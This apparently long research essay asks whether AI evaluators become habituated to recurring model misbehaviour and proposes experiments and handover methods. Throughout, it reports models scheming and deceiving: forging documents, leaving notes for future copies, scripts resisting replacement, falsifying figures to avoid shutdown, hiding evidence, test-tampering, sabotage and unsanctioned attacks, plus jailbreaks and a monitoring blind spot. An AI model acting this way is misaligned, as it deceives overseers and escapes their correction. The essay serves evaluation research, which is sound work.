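The strongest recommendation in this record dates from May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the model, even internally. The snapshot had forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these efforts would mostly have failed and that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe this way.

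Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its system card. It said that its own findings largely agreed with Apollo's, and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It blamed mainly the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and discovered that it had left out a set of training data meant to prevent this. Anthropic then trained the model further and released it. It had not rerun Apollo's tests on the final version, but believed from similar scenarios that the model's behavior was "now roughly in line with other deployed models".

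Apollo Research later ran the tests on the released version and published the results in June. When the instructions merely gave the model a goal, or gave it none, it schemed about half as often as the snapshot had, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the instructions stressed that only the goal mattered, the rate did not change significantly. Anthropic had fixed a good part of the problem, but its phrase "roughly in line" was generous.

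In the same post, Apollo softened its advice. It called its original statement a "soft recommendation" and wasn't sure whether it had been overly cautious. Its new wording recommended finding the cause and doing more safety training before deployment. Apollo's reasons for the change were that people had misunderstood the original statement, that the tests were artificial, and that it hadn't known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards the company planned.

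The change in wording looks more like second thoughts than habituation. Only weeks had passed, and the new wording still amounts to advice not to deploy this snapshot yet. It is also stronger in one respect, since it includes a warning that ordinary users would probably experience deception.

One of Apollo's comments does suggest a shifting standard. Apollo had been alarmed partly because the snapshot schemed much more than any model it had seen. It now added that this was before it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies that the snapshot would have stood out less a few weeks later. But another company's model doesn't make Claude Opus 4 any safer. A reviewer who is alarmed only by the worst model so far will be less alarmed each time someone builds a comparable one.

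### Working around restrictions since then

Apollo's next comparison had the opposite result. Averaged over 24 scenarios, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of cases, compared with 5.12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Apollo also reported where GPT-5 did worse. In one scenario, the model has to pass a measurement to an auditor, and an honest figure could get its organisation shut down. When given a strongly worded goal, GPT-5 falsified the figure in 21% of runs and o3 in 1%. The average alone would not have shown that GPT-5 was less honest in this scenario.

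Changing the definition of deception can change a measured deception rate as much as changing the model does. After the system card appeared, Apollo adopted a stricter definition for an impossible coding task, and GPT-5's rate on that task fell from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 scenarios count equally, the new definition alone lowered GPT-5's average by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the average that remained. Apollo announced the change, so readers can tell that the drop isn't progress. If a reviewer made the same change informally, readers would have no way to see it.

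AISI's April 2026 study of research sabotage also had mixed results. It gave models the beginning of an attempt to sabotage safety research and tested whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its visible output 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI wrote that the results "warrant close attention" and called for continued monitoring.

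OpenAI's wording about GPT-5.6 Sol is much milder. The company replayed real coding tasks from its own employees and counted how often the model did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Transformer quotes its conclusion that the rates were higher than for previous deployments but that "the absolute number remains low", at about one task in 400. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and inventing research results. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model during long coding jobs. But it didn't say what rate would no longer count as low, so it could use the same wording in the next system card even if the rate rose.

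OpenAI sounds even more resigned about safeguards. UK AISI found ways to defeat GPT-5.6's cybersecurity restrictions in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. "Jailbreaks are an endemic issue for AI models," OpenAI wrote in the same card, to explain why it gives trusted testers extra access. Jailbreaks are tricks by users rather than misconduct by the model, but the wording suggests that OpenAI has accepted them as a lasting problem.

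### Judged against the last model

Several of these passages use a rolling baseline, and some system cards rely on one openly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the company had already assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". A fault that Fable 5 already had wouldn't count as new, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the earlier assessment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise begins its case with "Experience with prior models", before turning to tests of Opus 4.6 itself.

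External evaluators reason this way too. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR worried that a model might pursue bad goals by a kind of instinct, without spelling them out in its visible reasoning. METR still considered this unlikely, partly "based on experience with previous models". This is sensible, because if a company trains two models in much the same way, the behavior of one is some evidence of how the other will behave.

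Comparing a model with its predecessor works best alongside a fixed limit. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, but it also projected the trend six months ahead and checked that even an aggressive forecast stayed under a time horizon of 20 hours, which it considered too low for catastrophe. It also noticed a flaw in its method, which defined an incremental step as one no bigger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. To avoid circular reasoning, it promised to use calendar time or computing power in future.

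An absolute description without a number isn't much better than a comparison with earlier models. Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 a "broadly well-aligned model, with low rates of undesirable behavior" in its system card. Without a definition of "low", what counts as low can change from one model to the next.

The GPT-5.6 card shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On biology requests that could serve either research or weapons, 8.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were unsafe, compared with 7.4% of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI described the results of its biology tests as a whole as a "slight safety regression relative to GPT-5.5", which is fair. But the unsafe share on these requests was almost double GPT-5.4's 4.5%, and only slightly above GPT-5.2's 7.9%. OpenAI published all four figures, but its summary mentions only the comparison with GPT-5.5.

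Evaluators can miss a large increase in misbehavior when it is spread over several models. Suppose a developer gives six successive models the same 500 coding tasks and finds test-tampering in 10, 13, 17, 22, 29 and 37 runs. None of the five increases is statistically significant. If two successive models were equally likely to tamper, chance would still produce a difference at least as large about three times in ten, or more often. Each card could therefore report that tampering was "similar to the last model". But the rate rose from 2.0% in the first model to 7.4% in the sixth, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. The evaluators could miss this without having become habituated or dishonest, because they never compared the sixth model with the first.

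### Why the wording softened

The main evidence that outside evaluators have begun to treat recurring misbehavior as normal is METR's "reassuring sign" and Apollo's rewritten advice. The possible explanations are that the misbehavior became less common, the evaluators' job or access changed, they came to understand the misbehavior better, or they got used to it.

A real fall in misbehavior explains some of Apollo's softer tone but none of METR's. The released Claude Opus 4 schemed less than the earlier snapshot in some settings, and GPT-5 deceived less than o3 on average. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. AISI found no clear trend in misbehavior as models became more capable.

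A change in what METR set out to assess explains much of how it now treats cheating. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it considered the risk that a model would sabotage its own developer. Three months later, it left that question out of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because a convincing answer might need much deeper collaboration with OpenAI, and it stated that it hadn't assessed the model's alignment. In June 2026 it again concentrated on capabilities, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk for the time being. When an evaluator is measuring capability, cheating is mainly a source of error. METR had asked why models cheat in its summer 2025 progress report, but in its GPT-5.6 report it asked whether the cheating pointed to a catastrophe. It could reach a less alarming answer to that question without raising its threshold for flagging misbehavior.

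OpenAI's influence over the text is a less likely cause of the change. Its communications and legal staff had to approve both METR reports, under terms METR described in almost identical words. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone either time. The arrangement might have made both reports gentler, but it doesn't easily explain why one was gentler than the other.

METR's own explanation is, in effect, better understanding. It said it was reassured because OpenAI didn't train the model to hide its reasoning, monitored internal use extensively, and told METR about incidents. This meets part of the standard for justified recalibration, since METR documented its reasons and outsiders can dispute them. They have grounds to do so, because catching many clumsy cases of misbehavior reveals little about how many careful ones go undetected. The incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts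 by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR acknowledged that nobody can use an ordinary pre-release test to check whether models are simply getting better at escaping notice.

METR moved cheating from a section on possible errors in its November report to the opening summary in June, and AISI gave the subject a whole article in July. If METR had got used to cheating, one would expect the subject to move towards the back of its reports, as it did in Ana's. This is evidence against habituation, but it is not very strong, because the cheating had become so disruptive that even a reviewer who was used to it would have had to lead with it. A behavior that stayed equally common for several generations would make a better test. AISI's rates for three OpenAI models come close, but AISI published them together in one article, so there are no successive reports to compare.

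Counting complaints can mislead as well. An early version of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version has 3 and 9. According to METR, Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the points, and some of the remaining issues were new. The lower count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that METR backed down.

### Evaluators who stayed critical

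In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it thought that more behaviors like those already found might have gone undetected. Two weeks later, METR announced that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. These were weaknesses in the company's defences rather than misconduct by a model, so they are weak evidence of where METR sets its threshold for flagging misbehavior. In a more relevant warning in October, METR wrote that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, which it had already noted in GPT-5.6 Sol, and argued that companies should treat the tools for observing these systems as critical to security.

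In its June 2025 post on Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research highlighted behavior it hadn't seen in previous models. In one transcript, an early snapshot of the model wrote scripts meant to keep restoring its preferred ethical rules after it was replaced. Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in its simplified test, but considered the scripts more rigorous than previous strategies. This suggests Apollo was alert to new behavior, but a reviewer who no longer reacts to test-tampering might still notice an unfamiliar trick at once.

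UK AISI's recent work is more direct counter-evidence because it concerns an old problem. In September 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. The institute still presented the result as a concern. It also openly reported a failure of its own, in which AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, UK AISI described the security changes it had made to its tests and published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

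## Would a newcomer flag what an experienced reviewer lets pass?

The effect of a new reviewer is hard to isolate in reports on AI models, because the model, the tests and the assignment usually change along with the reviewer. Conditions are steadier for inspectors of restaurants, factories and medical device plants, who return to the same site, check it against much the same rules, and sometimes hand it over to a colleague who has never been there. Researchers have used these handovers to test whether the new inspector reports more problems.

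### Restaurant inspectors in Florida

The closest comparison comes from restaurant inspections in Florida. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that an inspector who was new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

Some of a gap like this could come from differences in strictness. Suppose Carol, a lenient inspector, hands a restaurant over to Dave, who is strict. The count goes up, but it would have gone up even if Dave had been visiting for years. Because each inspector visits many restaurants, researchers can estimate how many violations Carol and Dave each usually cite and allow for the difference. If handovers from Carol to Dave raise the count by more than that difference, and handovers from Dave to Carol lower it by less, then being new probably raises the count too. The 13 to 18 percent is what remained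 after Jin and Lee controlled for inspectors' differing criteria.

They also ruled out two other explanations for the gap: that inspectors had become too friendly with the restaurants, and that the state had sent new inspectors mainly to restaurants that already looked bad.

But restaurants also adapted to their inspectors. A chef who knows that Carol always checks the fridge temperature will keep the fridge cold and may neglect the drains. Dave, who checks drains, will then find a lot wrong on his first visit, even if Carol's attention never slipped. Similarly, an AI developer might train away only the misbehavior its usual evaluator tests for, perhaps without meaning to. A new evaluator who ran the same tests would find nothing, so in this case changing the tests would matter more than changing the evaluator.

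Jin and Lee think the rest of the gap is probably due to greater attention on a first visit, though they inferred this and did not observe it. The extra attention may also fade quickly, since they compared a first visit with a second. So Ben, the invented newcomer who was alarmed by test-tampering, might be a newcomer for only one model.

### Factories and medical devices

The effect was much smaller in factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one company that checks suppliers for problems such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. When at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The company chose auditors for their languages, availability and ability to lead a team, so it probably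 wasn't sending returning auditors to the better factories.

The effect may be smaller partly because a team counted as familiar even if only one member had been there before. Most audits involved at least two people, and a new colleague could catch some of what the returning one missed.

In the same data, a factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first, and the third found about 1.3 fewer again, presumably because factories fixed what earlier audits had exposed. This decline is several times the effect of a returning auditor. If the researchers had not accounted for it, they would have mistaken the factories' improvement for complacency among returning auditors. Who paid for the audit also mattered more than whether the auditor had visited before. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did.

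General experience had the opposite effect to experience of a particular factory. Short and colleagues estimated that teams whose longest-serving member had been with the company for five years reported roughly 20% more violations than teams where that member had been there for one year. The benefit levelled off after about nine years. Seven additional in-house training courses were also associated with about one more reported violation per audit. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

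If these figures carried over to AI, replacing Ana, who has reviewed five model generations, with a first-year reviewer would lose far more than it gained. A reviewer with years of practice on other companies' models would be a better replacement.

Both of these studies count violations, and a lower count can mean that the site has improved. George Ball, who has researched medical devices, makes this objection in Today's Medical Developments and prefers to look at product recalls, which are hard to manipulate. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the outcomes of US Food and Drug Administration inspections with later recalls from the same plants. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

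Good inspection results generally predicted fewer recalls, but they became unreliable as an inspector gained experience of a particular plant. The risk of a recall was also 21% higher on an inspector's second visit to a plant and 57% higher on the third, compared with the first, whatever result the inspector recorded. INFORMS estimates that a rotating schedule would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a cut of 20%.

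That last number is a projection, since the researchers did not rotate anyone. Inspections are normally about two years apart, so a third visit comes about four years after the first. The estimate therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounts for everything else that changed at the plant over that time. Still, this is the only one of the three studies in which inspectors are checked against something they didn't write. The equivalent for AI would be to test whether a long-serving evaluator's verdicts are worse than a newcomer's at predicting which models go on to cause serious incidents.

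### Reporting more is not the same as seeing more

Ben may report more tampering than Ana because he notices more of it, or because he is more willing to call something tampering. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions made under uncertainty, separates these possibilities. It assumes that every transcript arouses some suspicion in the reader. Transcripts with real tampering arouse more on average, but some without tampering look more suspicious than some with it. The reader flags a transcript when their suspicion exceeds a personal threshold.

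Two proportions are needed to measure this. The hit rate is the share of tampered transcripts that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent transcripts that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

Sensitivity: d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

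Threshold: c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is how far apart the two kinds of transcript are in the reviewer's mind, measured in standard deviations. Someone who guesses has a d' of 0. The threshold c is 0 for a reviewer who leans neither way, positive for one who is reluctant to flag, and negative for one who flags readily. (These formulas assume that suspicion varies equally widely for both kinds of transcript.)

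Suppose Ana and Ben had these results:

| | Ana, the veteran | Ben, the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 25% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.64 | −0.67 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Threshold, c | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Ben catches more of the real cases but is worse at telling them from innocent ones. If both review 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain tampering, Ana flags 115, of which 70 are real, and Ben flags 305, of which 80 are real. Counting only reports, as the restaurant and factory studies did, would make it look as if Ben had found more than two and a half times as much as Ana.

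Whether Ben's way is better depends on how much harm a missed case would do. He finds ten more real cases than Ana but also raises 180 more false alarms. If each flag takes an hour to check, that is 18 hours of wasted checking for each additional case. This would be worthwhile if the case was a model sabotaging its developer's security, but probably not if it was a model skipping a slow test.

Ana could also catch 80% of the real cases, like Ben, by lowering her threshold. If her sensitivity stayed the same, she would then raise about 83 false alarms to Ben's 225. A manager who knew these numbers would therefore keep Ana and ask her to flag more. This might not be easy, because the students in the blue-dot experiments kept shifting their standard even after being asked to stay consistent. Still, problems with threshold and sensitivity call for different remedies. Instructions or a second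 reader may correct a threshold that has crept up, but a reviewer who can't tell tampering from debugging needs training or reassignment.

Real newcomers may well resemble Ben. Short and colleagues point to older research on government inspectors, which found that new ones had "a more policing, nit-picking attitude". They knew too little about the industry to judge which violations were dangerous, so they cited everything, while more experienced inspectors deliberately let some violations go. Such caution may explain part of the newcomers' higher count in Florida, but we can't tell how much from the count alone.

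The results from medical device plants suggest the opposite. When inspectors returned to a plant, their results lost much of their connection with recalls. If they had merely become more lenient, they would have given every plant a somewhat better result, and the good plants would mostly still have come out ahead of the bad ones. The weaker connection looks more like a loss of sensitivity, which would make Ana the one who discriminates less well.

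For AI, it is uncertain whether a newcomer would catch more than an experienced reviewer, and the answer may depend on the job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so changing a single setting hid an AI agent from it. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A newcomer could easily miss a flaw like that. But the METR staff member who did this work spent only three weeks on it, so the necessary familiarity may not take years to develop.

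### Newcomers from the same small world

A new AI evaluator almost certainly knows something about the models and probably knows some of the people too, whereas a restaurant inspector who takes over from a colleague may know nothing about the kitchen.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the same names recur. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems, at Anthropic, and worked with Redwood Research on the next one, at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues argue that judging whether today's safety methods will still work on future models may take expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. Many people with that expertise have worked at an AI company, collaborated with one or trained alongside people who did. A skilled replacement can therefore still share their predecessor's view of which behavior is alarming and which is a familiar nuisance.

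Evaluators from outside this circle often work within rules that others have set. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three published joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute in that position can contribute a new kind of case but has much less say over what counts as harm and how the results are scored.

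The other difficulty is that newcomers have read the same system cards as the veterans. Ben may never have tested a model before, but if he follows the field, he has seen several cards that describe a model's test-tampering as similar to its predecessor's, so he already shares the veterans' opinion of it. Reading about tampering can also show him where to look. He might then be better at finding it than a complete outsider, but less inclined to put it at the top of his report.

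*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how complete outsiders made a difference in another area of AI, face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial systems, but for years it didn't measure whether they worked equally well for different groups of people, so it missed that they were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. It began measuring this in 2019, after researchers outside the institute had published an audit called Gender Shades.

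These outsiders asked for a figure that nobody at the institute had been collecting. They didn't find the existing figures more shocking than its own staff did. The example is therefore a good argument for letting outsiders choose what to test, but a weaker one for having new people run the existing tests.

### What a newcomer takes as normal

Even someone with no ties to the field needs an idea of what is normal. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and measured later losses against that. The next generation began with smaller stocks and took those as the standard, so a sea could lose most of its fish without any one scientist seeing more than a moderate decline. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

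Papworth and colleagues (2009) looked for evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation and distinguished two forms. In personal amnesia, people forget what they once saw and come to believe that things were always roughly as they are now. In generational amnesia, younger people never knew the earlier conditions and nobody told them. The researchers also wanted independent evidence that the environment had really changed, a sensible precaution because older people can remember a decline that never happened. It is uncertain how often working professionals forget in either way, since they can consult records as well as their memories.

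Replacing Ana with Ben swaps one risk of forgetting for another. Ana is at risk of personal amnesia, because she saw the first model but may no longer remember how little it tampered. Ben is at risk of generational amnesia, because the first model he tests is likely to become his idea of an ordinary model.

Frequent rotation could even make matters worse. In the earlier hypothetical, tampering with tests rose from 10 runs in 500 to 37 over six of the developer's models. Suppose three evaluators in turn each cover two models. The first sees a rise from 10 to 13, the second from 17 to 22 and the third from 29 to 37. None of them sees a clear change, and the third starts out believing that tampering in 29 runs is normal. An evaluator who stayed for all six models would have seen both the 10 and the 37 and could have compared them, though she might not have thought to.

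A newcomer's idea of normal also depends on their background, so two people who have never reviewed a model may react differently to the same behavior. Someone who has spent ten years auditing banks would probably treat a falsified test result as grounds for dismissal, and might be appalled to find it in 6 runs out of 100. A programmer who works with AI agents every day may have seen them fake results many times and could already be used to it.

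### An experiment with veterans and newcomers

Retesting Ana on her old transcripts would show whether her judgment had changed, but not whether a replacement would do better. Testing that would require experienced reviewers and newcomers to judge the same material.

The factory audits suggest using three groups of reviewers:

- Veterans who have evaluated at least three generations of one developer's models.
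- Experienced evaluators who have never worked on that developer's models.
- Careful readers of code, such as software testers or security auditors, who have never evaluated an AI model.

With only veterans and beginners, nobody could tell whether a difference came from familiarity with these models or from general skill.

Each reviewer would read the same 200 transcripts, half from old models and half from new ones, in a different random order. Half of the transcripts from each generation would contain misbehavior. The organisers would give old and new models the same tasks and remove names, dates and software versions from the transcripts. Reviewers might still recognise a newer model by its style or competence, so at the end they should guess whether each transcript came from an old or a new model. If their guesses were much better than chance, the organisers hadn't hidden the generation.

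METR's *MALT* (2025) contains agent transcripts that people have checked by hand for behavior that undermines tests, such as reward hacking and deliberate underperformance, along with runs that METR confirmed as harmless. It could supply the older half of the set, though METR's staff would be unsuitable judges of any transcript they had already seen.

#### Settling some cases in advance

The organizers can't calculate a hit rate unless they know which transcripts contain misbehavior. A separate panel would have to decide this beforehand, without knowing which model produced each transcript. This should be feasible for overt cheating. In *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator labeled 305 coding transcripts without seeing the existing labels, and agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the model had taken a shortcut. Agreement on the exact type of shortcut was only 78.5%. One common disagreement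 was over whether the model had tampered with a test or bypassed it. The panel should therefore decide whether a model misbehaved before classifying the misbehavior.

Ambiguous behavior is harder to settle. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) had three software engineers check artificially generated examples of cheating, and they rejected more examples in the subjective categories, such as manipulating how a program runs. The panel should keep doubtful cases and mark them, because changes in a reviewer's standard ought to show up there first. It could use the "tough call" label from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which automated judges attach when an AI agent's action falls close to the limit of what the user allowed. The organisers would calculate hits and false alarms only from the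 settled cases, and for the tough calls they would just compare how often each group objects.

The choice of panel members could decide the result. If they were all veterans, their standard would count as correct, and a newcomer's valid objection to something they had stopped noticing would count as a false alarm. Many existing label sets have some of this problem. For example, everyone who labeled the 200 sampled transcripts for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had experience in AI research. A better panel would include people from other professions and rely where possible on checkable facts, such as whether a file had changed.

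#### What to ask, and how to score it

For each transcript, reviewers would say whether the model misbehaved and how seriously. They could use an adapted version of the scale in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which was made for faults in tests rather than in models. The scale runs from 0 (no evidence) through 1 (an ambiguous sign) and 2 (a clear violation) to 3 (a clear violation that affects the result). Reviewers would then say whether they would put the behavior in the summary of a public report, further down, or nowhere. Ana might give the tampering a 3 and still leave it out of the summary.

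Reviewers should judge each transcript before seeing any automated verdict, because seeing it first would draw veterans and newcomers towards the same answers. The human reviewers in that project could consult automated scanners' output for 742 of their transcripts, which was a reasonable way to save time there.

The organisers also should not score people by how often they agree with the panel. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automated evaluators with human judgments of whether an AI agent had followed its instructions on company policy. The evaluators matched the human verdict between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time, while a rule that always answered "compliant" would have scored 68.8%. That rule has a hit rate of zero because it never flags a violation. The agreement figure hides this, but calculating hits and false alarms separately would reveal it.

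The pattern of results would then narrow down the explanation:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Veterans put familiar kinds of misbehavior in the summary less often, but not unfamiliar kinds | They have become used to the familiar kinds |
| Veterans flag less of everything, and their sensitivity is as good as the newcomers' | They have a higher threshold generally, perhaps because of who stays in the job |
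| Newcomers flag much more, including many transcripts that the panel had cleared | They are inexperienced |
| Experienced evaluators from elsewhere catch more than veterans, with no more false alarms | A fresh but skilled reviewer sees better |

This reading of the table is valid only if the set includes some misbehavior that none of the reviewers has seen before. Otherwise, a generally lenient reviewer looks the same as one who has grown used to tampering.

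A further refinement would be to have evaluators experienced with one developer's models also judge transcripts from a developer they have never evaluated, much as the same inspector in the Florida study was new to one restaurant and familiar with another. Each evaluator would then be compared with themselves, which would largely cancel out differences in natural strictness. The comparison would be imperfect because models from different companies cheat in similar ways, so someone used to one company's cheating may be used to it everywhere.

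The main obstacle would be finding enough people. With 200 transcripts, one reviewer's threshold can be estimated to within about 0.25 either way, but thresholds also vary between reviewers. If their natural thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.4, groups of twelve would nearly always be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between Ana and Ben, but would miss a gap half that size more often than not. Groups of six would miss even the larger gap about a third of the time. Adding transcripts would do little to help, so the organisers would need to pool veterans from several organisations, each judging the developer they know best.

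The experiment could also test for shifting baselines, using only the newcomers. Before the main task, the organisers would randomly assign them to two groups for a week of practice, one reading transcripts from an old model that seldom cheated and the other reading transcripts from a recent model that often did. Both groups would learn the same written definition of cheating. If the group that started with the recent model then flagged fewer borderline cases in the main task, their first model had set their idea of what is normal.

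## What should a departing evaluator pass on, and when should the successor read it?

Ben may get his idea of an ordinary model from the first one he tests or from Ana's files. If she dismissed test-tampering as routine in those files, he can adopt her standard even if they never meet.

### Foam strikes and the words "in-family"

NASA passed on a lowered standard in much this way. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing on the way back to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing everyone aboard. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, although the original design rules did not allow for such strikes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to classify the strikes as "in-family", meaning that it had seen the problem before and understood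 it. A few months before the accident, a large piece of foam had hit a booster on another flight, and managers reviewing the next launch accepted the argument that the tank was safe to fly and posed no new concern.

The Board compared this with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters on several earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed. In both cases NASA gradually came to use a rolling baseline, judging new damage against damage it had already accepted.

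"In-family" implied both that foam had hit shuttles before and that NASA understood the problem. Anyone could confirm the first claim from flight records, but the second needed engineers to assess it, and the Board concluded that NASA didn't fully understand why the foam came off. An engineer who joined later and read only the label would have had no reason to separate the two claims. "Known issue" is just as ambiguous in a report on an AI model.

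Columbia is weaker evidence about rotation. The pattern returned even though NASA's staff changed considerably in the seventeen years between the accidents, so new people alone evidently don't prevent it. But the Board also blamed schedule pressure, tight budgets and a weak safety organisation, and we can't tell how much the label added to those. No one tested whether a newcomer who saw the raw flight records without the label would have objected. Columbia is also a selected case, because accident boards don't investigate "in-family" problems that turn out to be harmless.

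### One finding, written up twice

A good handover record gives the successor enough evidence to disagree with its conclusions. Ben needs Ana's raw evidence as well as her conclusions, including the transcripts she didn't flag, because he can't find out what she missed from the flagged ones alone.

Suppose Ana leaves after the fifth model and Ben takes over for the sixth. If her entry on test-tampering reads only "Known issue, unchanged," Ben can do little except copy it into his first report or ignore it, because he doesn't know what Ana counted, which earlier model she had in mind, or whether anyone disagreed.

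She could also write it like this:

| Part of the record | Ana's full entry |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | All 100 runs on the code-repair tasks, including those without tampering. All 100 from a year ago. |
| Test settings | Same tasks, tools and time limit as a year ago. One change: the model can now see which tests failed. |
| Definition applied | Tampering is an edit to a test that the user did not ask for and that lets broken code pass. Since the third model, we have not counted edits that the model admits to in its final message. |
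| Judgment | 6 runs of 100, compared with 2 of 100 a year ago. Moderate concern. Belongs in the body of the report and not in the summary. |
| Reasons | The developer showed us that the model can edit only a scratch copy of the tests. |
| Dissent | One of our three reviewers wanted it in the summary, because in two runs the model also deleted the log of its edit. |
| Nearly flagged | 5 runs with edits that the model admitted to, compared with 1 a year ago. 3 runs in which it labeled a failing test "unreliable" and skipped it. |
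| Open question | Would the model edit the real tests if it could reach them? We have not tried. |

Ben can now check whether "unchanged" is accurate. The rise from 2 runs to 6 could easily be luck, because a gap at least that large would turn up in more than a quarter of comparisons even if both models tampered equally often. But if Ben drops the exception for admitted edits, the counts become 3 and 11, and luck would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison in twenty. He may decide that the exception is sensible, but he can see that the conclusion depends on it and that the team introduced it two models ago.

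Part of the rise might come from the new setup rather than the model, because showing the model which tests failed also shows it which ones to edit. If the developer still offers the older model, Ben could run both under the same conditions. About 400 runs of each would usually be enough to distinguish a 2% rate from a 6% rate.

Ben can also test Ana's reason for relaxing. She was reassured because the model could reach only a scratch copy of the tests, so he can give it access to the real ones in an isolated system and see whether it edits those too. If it does, her reason no longer holds.

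Most of this takes little effort to keep, because software records the transcripts and settings automatically. The rest might take Ana an afternoon. She is most likely to leave out the definition and the near misses, because after five models the exception for admitted edits may no longer feel like a decision.

### The trouble with reading it first

A thorough record is also more persuasive than a thin one. If Ben reads Ana's entry before he looks at the sixth model, he will know that the expected answer is "moderate concern" and that tampering happens in about 6% of runs. He may then look for reasons to agree.

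Financial auditors have the same problem, because they usually plan this year's audit while looking at last year's papers. Experiments since the 1980s have generally found that auditors anchor on the earlier figure or plan and adjust it too little. A successor from a rival organisation might be more sceptical of the old papers than one from the same firm. Still, Ben gets no feedback when he adjusts too little.

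Forensic scientists developed sequential unmasking because a fingerprint examiner who has just studied a suspect's print may begin to see its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. The examiner first analyses the mark alone and writes down what is there, and only then sees the suspect's print. Dror and Kukucka extended the method in 2021 to expert judgments in general. They recommend ordering information by how relevant and objective it is and how strongly it could bias the expert.

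So Ben shouldn't get all of Ana's record at once. He should first get the tasks, the settings and the written definition, which he can't work without and which don't reveal her verdict. The past rates are objective, but the research on rare targets suggests they could easily sway him. Her judgments and reasons would sway him most, so they should come last.

### A blind first review, step by step

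The handover could work as follows:

1. A records manager who takes no part in the review divides Ana's record in two. The first part holds the tasks, settings, transcripts and written definition. The second holds her counts, exceptions, judgments and reasons, along with the dissents, near misses and open questions.
2. Ben reads transcripts from the sixth model mixed with some from the fifth. The old ones include runs that Ana flagged, nearly flagged and passed over, with nothing to show which is which.
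3. For each transcript he writes down whether the model misbehaved, how seriously, and where in a report he would put it.
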